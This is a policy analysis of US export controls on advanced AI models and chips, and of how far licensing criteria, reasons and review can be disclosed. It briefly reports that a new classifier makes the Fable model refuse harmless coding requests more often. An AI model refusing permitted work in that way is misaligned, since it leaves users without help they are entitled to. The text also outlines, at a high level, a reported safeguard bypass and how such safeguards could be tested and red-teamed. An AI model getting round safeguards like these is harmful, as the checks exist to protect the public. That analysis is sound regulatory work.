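On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models in a letter seen by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters. Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on security protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. DW reports that Anthropic also promised to detect and deal with security risks proactively. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed "to adhere to its commitments".

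Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the method in Amazon's report in more than 99 percent of cases. As a result, Fable refuses harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised the government early access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for testing and research.

The commitments resemble licence conditions, but they cover models that Anthropic has not yet built, whereas a licence condition applies only to the items in that licence. They are also vague. Anthropic can't easily prove that it is working hard enough on protocols, and the government can reimpose the controls if it decides the work is insufficient.

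### What people were told, and when

Measured against the three protections of published criteria, stated reasons and independent review, the episode did badly for everyone involved, though not equally badly.

| Group | Criteria | Reasons | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None in advance; terms emerged in talks | A legal ground on 12 June; evidence in later talks | By the officials who had imposed the order |
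| Customers | None, even for the approved list | Anthropic's statement on 12 June | One customer's lawsuit, filed on 23 June |
| Congress | Four members asked for them on 18 June | Partial answers at a hearing in July | Could question officials |
| The public | An unnamed official's remarks to the press | The leaked letter on 16 June; a short post by Lutnick on 30 June | None |

Customers had no warning, and many could not immediately tell whether the order affected them. National Law Review advised companies to search their internal tools and automated systems for hidden connections to either model, and to identify which foreign employees might have used them. Even after these checks, a company might not know when the models would return.

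An administration official came closest to stating a criterion, telling Axios that other models did not reach the bar Mythos had set and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. This explains why the government singled out Anthropic. It also offers an answer to the suspicion that officials were punishing the company, which the Pentagon had blacklisted in March after it refused to allow certain military and surveillance uses. But a developer that heard about the bar only after the order could not have planned for it, and it cannot measure whether a model is at "Mythos level".

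Anthropic says the industry has no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is, so governments have no agreed standard for when to act. It is drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft would score a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion. The companies bound by such a standard would be writing it, so a government has good reason to check it before using it.

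On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions about the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding, whether Commerce had judged all models by the same standard, what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted, and who would decide. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that, in their view, ECRA requires before Commerce controls an emerging technology. They asked for a reply by 26 June and offered to hold a classified meeting if necessary.

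At a House hearing reported by S&P Global (2026) on 17 July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. He said "is informed" letters do not require the sign-off from State, Defense and Energy that licence applications normally need. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had called the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on "our evaluation of the risks". Anthropic had already said publicly that the order followed a report by Amazon's researchers.

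When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, which tests AI models. Anthropic says that researchers at the same centre tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts can be true, because a model with excellent safeguards may still be too risky to release. The centre's assessment is therefore the most important document in the case, but neither Kessler nor Anthropic made enough of it public to show how the government concluded that models with "strong" safeguards posed an "unacceptable risk".

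Kessler's point about procedure is reasonable for an emergency, because agencies that take 30 days to comment on a licence can't help with an urgent decision on a Friday afternoon. Several parts of the government were involved, including the Treasury, the White House and the National Security Agency, but mainly through meetings and phone calls, without the formal steps that apply to licence applications.

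The way the order ended also kept the normal safeguards from applying. Lutnick had told Anthropic in his letter how to apply for a licence, and if BIS had refused one, ECRA would have entitled Anthropic to the reasons. Instead, the government removed the licence requirement after private negotiations. BIS therefore never had to explain a denial, and there is no formal decision for other developers to study.

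The order will still affect other developers. Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could make the next company come forward under the voluntary executive order. Kessler replied that the industry now knew BIS could restrict a model if its developer stayed outside the scheme. A developer with a new model therefore has a strong incentive to show it to the government first, but can't look up what it would have to show to get approval.

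## Whether criteria can be published without helping evasion

Nvidia's chips for China are the best evidence that publishing a test helps companies get around it. The US government has restricted these chips three times since 2022, and each time Nvidia has looked for a design that the new limits didn't cover.

### Nvidia's redesigned chips

Under the October 2022 rule, BIS controlled a chip only if its processing performance reached a limit equal to 4,800 in today's TPP and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, the figure in ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). Link speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to each other.

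A chip escaped control if it fell below the limit on either total processing performance (TPP) or link speed, and Nvidia lowered the link speed. It sold China the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with links that ran at 400 gigabytes per second, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Both chips' TPP stayed above the limit, and the H800's was more than three times the limit. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

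BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the link-speed test. Export Compliance Daily reported officials as saying that a new "performance density" threshold would capture the A800 and H800. In fact both chips already exceeded 4,800 TPP, so dropping the link test was enough to catch them. Density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres, did a different job. Without it, a buyer could get the same computing power from a larger number of smaller chips, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explained. The revised rule put data-centre chips into two bands:

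- The stricter band covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.
- The lower band covered chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. An exporter could notify BIS of a sale to China, and the government would decide within 25 days whether it needed a licence.

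The lower band was meant to let BIS look at chips just under the main limit, but the H20, which Nvidia announced the next month, fell just below the band. Link speed no longer counted, so Nvidia gave the H20 a faster link than the one it had slowed down for the A800. The figures below follow from Nvidia's specifications.

| Chip | Link speed (GB/s) | TPP | Density | Limits it stayed under | Restricted in |
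|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 400 | 4,990 | 6.0 | Link speed of 600 | October 2023 |
| H800 | 400 | 15,830 | 19.4 | Link speed of 600 | October 2023 |
| H20 | 900 | 2,370 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 and density of 3.2 | April 2025 |

The letter restricting the H20 restored link speed as a criterion and added memory bandwidth. According to Nvidia (2025), the government's stated concern was that the chips might end up in a supercomputer in China.

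These redesigns defeated the rules to different degrees. The A800 lost a third of the A100's link speed and none of its processing performance. To get the H20 under the 2023 limits, Nvidia had to cut about 85 percent of the H100's TPP. The H20 was still good at running finished models but much worse at training new ones. So the 2023 rule achieved much of its purpose even though Nvidia designed a chip around it, because BIS had picked a better thing to measure.

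### Whether secrecy would have stopped Nvidia

Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, complained in December 2023 that "We just draw the line, and they engineer around the line," according to Fierce Sensors' *Raimondo calls out Nvidia, others that sell AI chips to China*. Fortune (2023) reported her saying that if a company redesigned a chip to get around the line, she would control it "the very next day". The Economist's *Picking losers* called this bombastic, since her department had taken a year to deal with the previous workaround. The government then took about 17 months to restrict the H20. Those delays probably did more harm than publishing the criteria. Raimondo wanted more money for BIS and compared its $200 million budget to the cost of a few fighter jets.

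Secrecy would have made little difference to Nvidia, because a company has to know which chips it may ship. In a filing quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China*, Nvidia said that the private letter of August 2022 covered future chips that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and chip-to-chip speed. An engineer who read the word "both" could have worked out that a slower link was enough to keep a chip outside the letter's terms, six weeks before BIS published anything. The 2025 letter also led to new designs. The Congressional Research Service reports that Nvidia then planned a chip called the B30, with a different type of memory from the one BIS controls.

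BIS could have left Nvidia unsure which chips it would approve by requiring a licence for every data-centre chip and refusing some without explanation. Nvidia might then have decided that designing a chip for China was too risky. But this would also have discouraged harmless sales. Commenters on the 2022 rule warned BIS that companies which couldn't understand it would "over-comply" and give up lawful business. They also pointed out that the performance figure could be calculated in several ways. BIS denied that only specialists could understand the rule, but it accepted the point about the calculation and replaced the figure with TPP.

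Raimondo proposed a "more continuous discussion with industry" in which the government made its intentions clear. The government would tell companies more, so that Nvidia could not treat a chip just below the limit as what the government wanted. Nvidia's spokesperson replied that the company was following "the government's clear guidance".

The evasion argument is stronger for companies that BIS doesn't deal with directly. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that Changxin, a Chinese memory maker, recalculated the features of its chips to fall below the 2022 limits. BIS would never have sent Changxin a letter explaining those limits, so publication probably helped it. Secrecy would have achieved less against Huawei, which was on the Entity List when it sold its Honor business in 2020. BIS didn't list Honor, so Honor could work with American suppliers again. Even if the listing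 had been secret, Huawei would have learned that it was restricted as soon as its suppliers stopped shipping.

Advance notice causes a separate problem. BIS said that delaying the 2022 rule by six months would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment. That is a good reason to publish a rule on the day it takes effect, but not to keep it secret afterwards.

### The conditions BIS published in January 2026

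Some of the conditions in BIS's January 2026 rule on chips for China are surprisingly hard to get around.

Besides limiting TPP, the rule caps memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip moves data to and from its memory, at just under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has a bandwidth of about 4,800 and AMD's MI325X about 6,000. BIS counts memory both inside and outside the chip's package, so a designer can't lower the figure by moving memory out of the package.

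A chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) interprets this as excluding designs made solely for export. BIS caps shipments to China and Macau at half of American shipments, measured in TPP from the chip's American launch. A chip made only for China has no American sales, so its limit is zero. Before Nvidia sells 50,000 H200s to a Chinese cloud company, it must have shipped at least 100,000 in the United States, and more if China has already received some. Publishing this condition does not help Nvidia design around it. However, the cap applies only to chips that need a licence, so it does not restrict a new design below the control list's thresholds.

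The supply condition is a promise about the exporter's own production plans, and BIS can check it only with the exporter's data. Morgan Lewis advises companies to keep production forecasts and capacity reports as proof. The condition protects American customers from shortages and has little to do with how the Chinese buyer uses the chips.

The exporter must describe to BIS how the buyer screens its customers and what physical security the site has. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that the weights of models trained on the chips will go only to parties named in the application, unless BIS agrees to others. BIS calls for "rigorous" screening but sets no minimum, so a buyer knows what BIS will look at but not how good its screening has to be.

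The testing condition is more precise, requiring an independent laboratory to check the chips' total processing performance (TPP), memory bandwidth, link speed and memory capacity against the application. Because the laboratory chooses the sample, knowing the test would do little to help a company pass off stronger chips as weaker ones.

BIS still has no published test for the final case-by-case decision, and it kept other discretion too. It can disqualify a laboratory "at any time and for any reason", including by a letter to a single exporter, and it can check the exporter's claims by any method it thinks appropriate. There is a good case for keeping those methods private, because a company that knew which records BIS would inspect could tidy up only those. It is harder to see how telling a laboratory why it had lost its status would help anyone evade the rule.

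The day before the new rule took effect, the White House announced a 25 percent tariff on imported chips in the same performance range. According to Morgan Lewis, it exempted chips for American data centres, research, startups and several other domestic uses, and it let the Commerce Secretary approve more exemptions. The tariff therefore falls mainly on chips that pass through the United States on their way abroad. H200s for China have to take that route because Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan and the laboratory has to test them in the United States. The tariff on a chip with a customs value of $30,000 would be $7,500.

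The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and ECRA forbids BIS to charge for licences. The Congressional Research Service had raised both points about the earlier plan to take 15 percent of Nvidia's H20 revenue. A tariff on imports may avoid these objections, but it makes the published conditions harder to interpret. The required testing confirms what is in the shipment, but it also brings the chips into the country, where the government can tax them, so an outsider can't tell how much each purpose mattered.

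### Thresholds, conduct and signs of fraud

The January conditions combine technical thresholds with requirements about conduct. Licensing officers also use risk indicators, which are signs that a buyer may be lying. Publication affects each differently.

| Kind of criterion | Example | What a company does once it knows | What the regulator can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical threshold | TPP below 21,000 | Changes the product | The number and how to calculate it |
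| Conduct requirement | Screening customers, keeping records, testing | Changes how it operates | The requirement and the minimum standard, but not inspection plans |
| Risk indicator | A new company with no customers orders thousands of chips | Explains the sign if honest, hides it if not | General warning signs, but not how officials combine them |

Conduct requirements are the easiest to publish. A company could forge the records it has to keep, but surprise inspections protect against forgery better than a secret rule, which honest companies couldn't follow.

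Risk indicators lose some of their value when fraudsters learn about them. If officials are known to distrust buyers without a website, front companies will set one up. Yet the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes some of these signs as "red flags". Its 2023 changes added new ones to help foundries, which manufacture chips to other companies' designs, recognise restricted designs from China, according to *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). BIS had little choice but to publish them, because it doesn't see the orders foundries receive.

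Publishing red flags also helps enforcement. Many export rules apply only if a company knows about a forbidden use, and Morgan Lewis notes that knowledge includes being aware of a high probability of such use. A company that ignored a published red flag will find it hard to claim it didn't know. BIS can still withhold the signs that only it can see, such as the same address turning up in several exporters' applications.

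The effect of publishing a technical threshold depends largely on which side of it the company wants to be on. Under an export denial, the company tries to stay below the threshold, but the government would prefer the buyer to have no capable chip at all, so every useful chip below the threshold is a partial failure. Under a safety standard, the company has to reach the threshold before it can sell. If a carmaker redesigns a car until it passes a crash test, the car is safer, which is what the regulator wanted.

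Companies can cheat on safety tests as well. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and ran the engine cleanly only during the test. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring emissions on the road. The fraud worked because the test was so predictable that a car could detect it. Publishing the emissions limit hadn't caused the fraud, and hiding the limit would have left honest carmakers without a target.

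### The H20 and Fable 5 under a safety rule

Safety rules can also contain thresholds that companies want to stay below. Suppose an American safety law required data centres to report large training runs on chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more. An operator could fill its building with H20s and report nothing. It would need almost seven of them to match the processing performance of one H100, which would be expensive, but it could still train a large model. This would be as much of an evasion as the A800 was.

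The regulator could fix this without hiding anything, by counting the data centre's total computing power, as the November 2026 rule does for remote access. An operator would then gain nothing by switching to weaker chips, since it would need more of them to do the same work.

Suppose the law instead required every AI chip to refuse to run altered firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip. Nvidia would use the published specification to make the H20 comply, and its customers would get a more secure chip. Publication helps here because Nvidia has to meet the standard, and meeting it requires the security the regulator wants.

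The same contrast applies to AI models. BIS's short-lived control on model weights covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Congressional Research Service. A developer could have avoided the control by training with slightly fewer operations, or by publishing the weights, which would have let anyone use a model that BIS thought too risky to export.

For a model like Anthropic's Fable 5, a regulator could set a standard to reach. It might announce that safeguards must block at least 99 percent of requests for help with certain kinds of hacking, while keeping the test requests secret. Suppose it draws 300 such requests at random and the model has to block them all. A model that really lets through 1 percent would pass with a probability of

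$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

A weak model would have only about a 5 percent chance of passing on one attempt, even if its developer knew everything about the test except the questions. The regulator would need new questions for each attempt. Otherwise, the developer could keep trying. The developer could also pass by making the model refuse every request about code, which would be safe but would drive customers away.

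The test's weakness is that attackers don't pick their requests at random. Someone who finds one wording that gets past the safeguards can use it repeatedly, and a model can block 99 percent of ordinary attempts and still have such a flaw. The regulator would also need skilled people to spend a fixed time trying to break the safeguards. It could publish how long they would have, what access they would get and what would count as a serious break. Results would still vary between teams, and officials would sometimes have to judge how serious a particular flaw was. In June 2026, Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious a flaw was and had no agreed test to apply.

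## Whether reasons can be given when the evidence is classified

A published test helps a refused company only if the company learns which part it failed. BIS may have based that finding on an informant's report or an intercepted message that it can't show to anyone outside the government, but it may still be able to tell the company what the problem is.

### What a refused applicant gets now

Within five days of deciding to refuse a licence, BIS must write to the applicant. According to BIS's *Denial of license applications*, the section of the EAR on refusals, this notice of intent to deny has to include:

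- the statute and regulation behind the decision
- the specific considerations that led to it, as far as national security and foreign policy allow
- any changes to the application that would allow BIS to reconsider
- the name of an official who can discuss the case
- how to appeal

The applicant has 20 days to respond. If the response changes BIS's mind, BIS will tell the applicant. Otherwise the refusal becomes final on the 45th day "without further notice", and the applicant has another 45 days to appeal within the Commerce Department. An exporter that sends new documents and hears nothing knows that they did not persuade BIS, but does not know whether BIS thought them irrelevant or forged.

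The security exception applies only to the specific considerations behind a denial. BIS must still state the legal basis and any changes to the application that would help, although it can decide that no change would. It could tell an exporter to drop one customer from the deal without revealing what it knows about that customer.

But the regulation sets no minimum level of detail. A notice that mentions only a "risk of diversion" might comply if BIS considers everything else too sensitive, and it would be hard to challenge because ECRA excludes most BIS decisions from the APA. The notice also goes only to the applicant, usually the seller.

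BIS publishes its reasons for adding companies to the Entity List in the Federal Register, but usually gives only a sentence or two for each company or group of companies. When it listed the Chinese memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory in December 2022, it said the company might pass goods to others already on the list. Readers learned what kind of risk BIS saw, but not which product or transaction prompted the concern. A listed company can ask an interagency committee to remove it. The committee adds companies by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote, so the company has to satisfy every agency without knowing what evidence each one found convincing.

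### Ralls and the unclassified evidence

An American court required more than this in a case about wind farms. Ralls Corporation belonged to two Chinese nationals who were senior managers at Sany, a Chinese manufacturer. In March 2012 it bought four companies developing wind farms in Oregon. According to Martin (2015), in *CFIUS*, one site was near a Navy base that trained drone pilots, and Ralls agreed to move that project.

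Ralls had not notified the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the group of agencies that checks foreign purchases of American businesses for security risks. On CFIUS's recommendation, President Obama ordered Ralls in September 2012 to sell the companies within 90 days and clear the sites within 14.

Ralls had met CFIUS officials, submitted arguments and answered questions, but had never seen the evidence against it. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S.* (Henderson, 2014), the D.C. Circuit held that this violated due process. Before the President acted, the government should have told Ralls about the planned action, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it respond. Talking to officials was not enough, because Ralls "never had the opportunity to tailor its submission" to their concerns.

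The court took this rule from cases about groups that the State Department had designated as foreign terrorist organisations. If those groups are entitled to the unclassified evidence, it is hard to argue that security justifies withholding it from a wind-farm company. The government could still withhold classified evidence, and the President did not have to disclose his thinking on sensitive questions. The statute barred courts from reviewing his decision, but they could still review whether the procedure leading to it was constitutional.

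In November 2014, a lower court ordered CFIUS to hand over the unclassified material, consider a written reply and make a new recommendation. CFIUS had to list any unclassified documents it withheld under executive privilege and explain why. Mondaq's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review* reports that CFIUS produced 3,487 pages and claimed privilege over parts of only two documents.

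Ralls still had to give up the wind farms. The two sides settled in 2015, and CFIUS allowed a sale to a named investor. Steptoe's *Ralls and US Government Settle Only CFIUS Suit in History* notes that neither court had shown interest in second-guessing the security judgement.

The main criticism of *Ralls* is that a company can receive thousands of pages and still not learn the fact that mattered. The law firm Wiley's *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls* predicted that the unclassified material would not tell Ralls enough to address the government's concerns. Trade reporters quoted by Inside Defense also expected the ruling to do little for the transparency of CFIUS reviews. The case shows that a security agency can disclose a great deal when a court orders it to, but it is much weaker evidence that disclosure changes decisions.

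Ralls also had an advantage over most licence applicants because it already owned the companies. According to Mondaq, the court left open whether a binding contract to buy something would be enough. Anthropic's position in June 2026 was closer to Ralls's, since it owned its models and was already selling access to them. Anthropic could have argued that *Ralls* entitled it to the government's unclassified test results, though the government would have replied that an emergency allowed it to act first.

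### British hearings that the challenger cannot attend

In Britain, a judge can also examine the classified evidence. The Justice and Security Act 2013 lets a court hold part of a civil case in secret if disclosure would damage national security. The government then prepares an open set of evidence for everyone and a closed set for the judge. The challenger and its ordinary lawyers must leave during closed sessions.

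A special advocate, who is a lawyer with a security clearance, stays behind to represent the challenger's interests. The advocate reads the closed evidence, questions the government's witnesses and can argue that some of the closed evidence should be open. The judge must also consider ordering a summary of the closed evidence for the challenger, but the summary must not contain anything that would damage national security.

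Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT), a British pressure group, went through this procedure when it challenged licences for arms that Saudi Arabia might use in Yemen. It lost in 2017. The Independent reported that the secret evidence included Saudi data on jet operations, high-resolution images and British assessments of bomb damage. The court accepted that CAAT's own evidence of unlawful attacks was substantial but called it "only part of the picture". CAAT could not tell whether the secret evidence was accurate.

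The special advocates joined CAAT in asking for permission to appeal, according to CAAT's *Information related to the appeal*. The appeal went ahead on both open and closed grounds, according to 1 Crown Office Row's *Judgment handed down in CAAT appeal over the licensing of UK-produced arms* (2019). CAAT won. Britain's published criteria required the government to refuse a licence if there was a clear risk that the arms would be used in serious violations of the laws of war. The judges found that the government had not tried to decide whether past Saudi attacks had broken those laws.

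In *Campaign Against the Arms Trade v Secretary of State for International Trade* (2019), the Court of Appeal gave both an open and a closed judgment. The judges could explain this mistake in the open one because it was a flaw in the government's method, so they didn't need to describe a satellite image or name a source. The government had to take the decisions again. In July 2020 it concluded that any violations had been isolated incidents, and it resumed licensing.

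The Palestinian human rights organisation Al-Haq was less successful. In September 2024 Britain suspended licences for equipment that Israel might use in Gaza, but continued to allow exports of F-35 fighter parts to a shared international programme. In *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade*, Chamberlain (2025) describes ordering the government to produce open and closed versions of the material behind that decision.

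The judgment in *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade* (Males and Steyn, 2025) uses open material to set out the advice from two ministers and the options that officials presented. It also states that the government thought there was a clear risk of serious violations but wanted to protect the F-35 programme for the sake of international security.

Al-Haq argued that Britain should have tried to persuade its partners to stop supplying Israel. The judges replied that the closed evidence showed this was unrealistic. Special advocates had seen that evidence, but Al-Haq could not know whether they had spotted its weaknesses. Al-Haq lost on other grounds too, mainly because the judges thought a British court should not decide the disputed questions of international law. The Court of Appeal (2025) refused permission to appeal. GLAN, a legal group that worked with Al-Haq, complains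 of an "accountability gap" in *Court of Appeal refuses challenge to F-35 exports*, but it is objecting to the courts' refusal to decide those questions, not to the closed hearing.

Closed hearings are usually criticised because special advocates generally can't discuss the case with the people they represent once they have read the closed evidence. CAAT and Al-Haq were challenging approvals of arms for other people, so they had limited first-hand knowledge of the disputed facts. A refused data centre would know far more about its own customers. If the closed evidence included an intelligence report that one of its directors had met a Chinese general in Singapore on a certain day, the special advocate couldn't ask the director where he had been.

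In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that the government must tell terrorism suspects under control orders enough about the allegations against them to give their special advocates effective instructions. These orders could confine suspects to their homes for much of the day. British courts have not extended the rule to every closed hearing, and a company that has lost a chip sale has a weaker claim to it than someone confined to his home.

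### What Kadi had to be told

In October 2001 a United Nations committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of al-Qaeda, and the European Union froze his assets. The European Court of Justice annulled the freeze in 2008, partly because nobody had told him the reasons. The European Commission then sent him the UN committee's short summary of the reasons, invited his comments and kept the freeze in place.

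In its second judgment on his case, known as *Kadi II* (2013), the court held that the EU authorities had to give Kadi a summary of the reasons, consider his reply carefully and, when he sued, show the judges that the facts supported at least one sufficient reason. The authorities could keep evidence from Kadi for security reasons, but they couldn't use secrecy to stop the judges from checking it. The judges would decide whether the secrecy was justified and could give him a summary of the evidence instead. The judges also had to consider how far to trust evidence he had been unable to answer.

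The UN committee's summary shows roughly how specific a reason has to be. The committee said Kadi had owned companies in Albania that passed money to extremists. The court found this too vague because it did not identify the companies or the extremists, or give a date. The committee also said he had been a major shareholder in a Bosnian bank where people might have planned an attack on an American facility in Saudi Arabia. This was specific enough for Kadi to answer that he had invested in the bank for commercial reasons, and the authorities produced no evidence that the planning had taken place. None of the other reasons had enough support either, so he won.

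Most critics of *Kadi II* worry about security. The Commission never had the underlying evidence, which belonged to governments that had supplied information to the UN. Advocate General Yves Bot, who advised the court, had recommended a lighter review, partly out of respect for the Security Council's role. Under the court's approach, a government might have to lift a justified restriction because an ally won't share its source. BIS would face the same problem if it refused a licence for a data centre because of a foreign intelligence report that it wasn't allowed to show a judge.

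The procedures differ most in what happens to a reason that the affected party never sees.

| Procedure | What the affected party gets | Who checks the secret evidence | Effect of a secret reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS's notice of intent to deny | The legal basis and whatever else BIS considers safe to disclose | Government officials | BIS can rely on it |
| *Ralls* | The unclassified evidence | Government officials | The President can rely on it |
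| British closed hearing | The open evidence and any summary the judge orders | A judge, helped by a special advocate | The judge can rely on it |
| *Kadi II* | A summary specific enough to answer | A judge | The judge can rely on it, but may give it less weight. If the judge can't see the evidence, it doesn't count. |

### The file on Yangtze Memory

How much BIS could disclose depends on what its files contain, and a lawsuit over Yangtze Memory's listing gives some idea of their contents. In September 2023, the company's law firm, Husch Blackwell, requested the proposals that had led the interagency committee to list Yangtze Memory and its Japanese subsidiary. BIS did not produce them, so Husch Blackwell (2024) sued under FOIA.

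BIS found 553 pages and at first withheld all of them. According to WorldECR's *US court rejects BIS bid to withhold Entity List documents* (2025), it later released ten pages in full and 124 in part, and then another seven. So about a quarter of the pages contained something that BIS could disclose.

In October 2025, Judge John Bates ruled that BIS had not justified withholding the rest. BIS had relied on FOIA's exemption for classified information, saying that the records were top secret and that releasing them would cause "grave damage". Bates said BIS also had to explain why disclosure would threaten national security.

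BIS had also relied on ECRA's confidentiality clause, but Bates read the clause's phrase "other operations" narrowly. He held that the clause protects information only if it comes from an operation similar to those it lists, such as licence applications and enforcement. He also pointed out that Congress had made transparency one of ECRA's policies. If other courts agree, BIS will find it harder to use the clause to protect its internal reasoning, at least for the Entity List. The ruling helps a refused licence applicant much less, because the clause lists licence determinations.

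But Yangtze Memory's lawyers did not get the documents. Bates denied both sides' requests for judgment and declined to read the records at that stage, which left BIS free to offer a better explanation. The company has a separate lawsuit over the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. *DOD Says Chipmaker Belongs On Chinese Military List* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports that the Pentagon told the judge in May 2026 that it had "substantial" evidence for the label because the company's products have military applications.

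### A summary for the data centre in Singapore

Take the Singaporean data centre again, with BIS unaware that a Chinese cloud company has sold its stake in the biggest customer. Suppose some of BIS's evidence is public and some comes from an informant. BIS could send the data centre a summary like this one:

> BIS intends to refuse the application to ship 10,000 H200 chips to your data centre because it sees an unacceptable risk that a company headquartered in China will use them. BIS believes that a Chinese cloud company controls your largest customer, based on classified information and an extract from the company register dated March of last year (copy enclosed). The application allocates 40 percent of your capacity, or about 63 million TPP, to this customer. The licensing threshold for computing provided to companies headquartered in China is 12 million TPP. You described how you screen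 customers but did not name this customer's ultimate owner. BIS has no objection to the physical security of your site. It will reconsider if you show that no Chinese company controls the customer, or if you limit the customer's access to less than 12 million TPP. You and the exporter may reply within 20 days.

The data centre would see at once that the extract is out of date. It could send the current register and the contract of sale, and name the new owner. If the capacity figure was wrong, it could correct that too, or it could accept the lower limit if it needed the chips more than it needed the customer. It would know from the fourth point that it didn't need to change its guards and locks.

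The informant would be fairly safe. Anyone can read the company register, so enclosing the extract from it would reveal little. The data centre's operator would learn that classified information exists, but not whether it came from a person, a satellite or an intercepted email.

The summary would be harder to write if the informant had told BIS that the sale was a sham and that the Chinese company still ran the customer. BIS could say it "is not satisfied that the sale ended Chinese control". The data centre could answer with proof of payment, board minutes and an offer to let an auditor inspect the customer's accounts. But if only two people knew about the sham, even BIS's brief statement might put one of them in danger. BIS might then have to ask for ownership records for every large customer, without saying which one worried it. The data centre would have more work, but would still know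 that the problem was ownership.

A summary could also help a dishonest buyer. If the sale was a sham, the Chinese company would learn that BIS doubted it and could prepare more convincing paperwork. BIS can reduce this risk by asking for evidence that is hard to fake, such as bank records it can check with the bank. BIS doesn't have to accept the reply, and the buyer gets no chips while BIS investigates.

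American officials normally mark each paragraph of a classified document with its level of secrecy, so someone drafting a summary can start with the unclassified paragraphs. The agency that supplied the intelligence would still have to check the summary, because individually harmless facts can reveal a source when combined. Five days is probably too short for that check in a difficult case. BIS could send the legal basis first and the summary a few weeks later, provided that the 20 days for a reply started only when the summary arrived.

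In a few cases BIS won't be able to disclose even the general subject of its concern. A special advocate would be most useful in these cases, especially if the advocate could talk to the data centre before reading the secret file. The data centre could explain who its customers were, who owned them and which had recently changed hands. The advocate might then recognise an outdated fact in the file without having to ask about it.

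## Whether courts can review a licensing decision

Suppose the data centre in Singapore sends the current company register in response to BIS's summary, and BIS still refuses the licence. The seller can appeal to the head of BIS about almost any mistake, but he runs the agency that made it. A judge would be independent, but ECRA lets a judge review very little.

### Appeals and petitions inside the government

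*Part 756* of the EAR lets anyone "directly and adversely affected" by a decision of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) appeal to the Under Secretary of Commerce who runs the agency. The seller would clearly qualify. The data centre might too, since it loses the chips, but BIS could argue that the refusal affects it only indirectly.

The company has to set out its whole argument in writing within the 45 days allowed. It can ask for an informal hearing, which the Under Secretary may refuse. He must decide within a "reasonable time" and give written reasons, and his decision is final. BIS's original decision stays in force during the appeal unless he suspends it.

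This could work well for an honest mistake, such as an outdated register. It is less promising when BIS made a deliberate choice, because the Under Secretary may have approved that choice himself. He can also pass the appeal to another BIS official, and Part 756 does not require that official to be new to the case. An appeal by Anthropic in June 2026 would have been even odder, because Commerce Secretary Lutnick had signed the order and his own subordinate would have had to overrule him.

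Part 756 also excludes several kinds of decision from appeal. A company can't appeal against a regulation, such as a new TPP threshold, though it can ask BIS at any time to change it. Most penalties have a separate hearing process. Most importantly, a company can't use Part 756 to seek removal from the Entity List.

A company challenges its listing by petitioning the End-User Review Committee, the interagency body that listed it. The committee's members come from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury. If the petition fails, the company can't appeal to the Under Secretary who heads BIS. This rule has some logic, since an appeal would let the Under Secretary overrule other departments, but it means nobody outside the committee has to review the evidence.

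In July 2020 BIS listed Changji, a spinning mill in Xinjiang belonging to the Hong Kong clothing group Esquel, for using forced labour. Changji denied it and petitioned for removal. After a year Esquel sued. During talks with the government, the group complained that officials could not give "any concrete timeline" for removal, according to Just Style. Changji was still on the list when an appeals court ruled in July 2022.

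### What ECRA takes away from the courts

A single sentence in the U.S. Code's *§4821. Administrative procedure* (2024) lists the parts of the APA that do not apply to BIS's work under ECRA.

| Part of the law | What it normally gives a company | Under ECRA |
|---|---|---|
| Rulemaking (section 553) | Notice of a proposed rule and a chance to comment | Removed |
| Hearings and licensing (sections 554 to 558) | Brief reasons for a refusal, and usually a warning before an agency withdraws a licence | Removed, though ECRA has its own duty to explain denials |
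| Court review (sections 701 to 706) | A judge who can overturn a decision that is arbitrary or breaks the law | Removed |
| Freedom of information (section 552) | A right to request records, and to sue for them | Remains, subject to the confidentiality clause |

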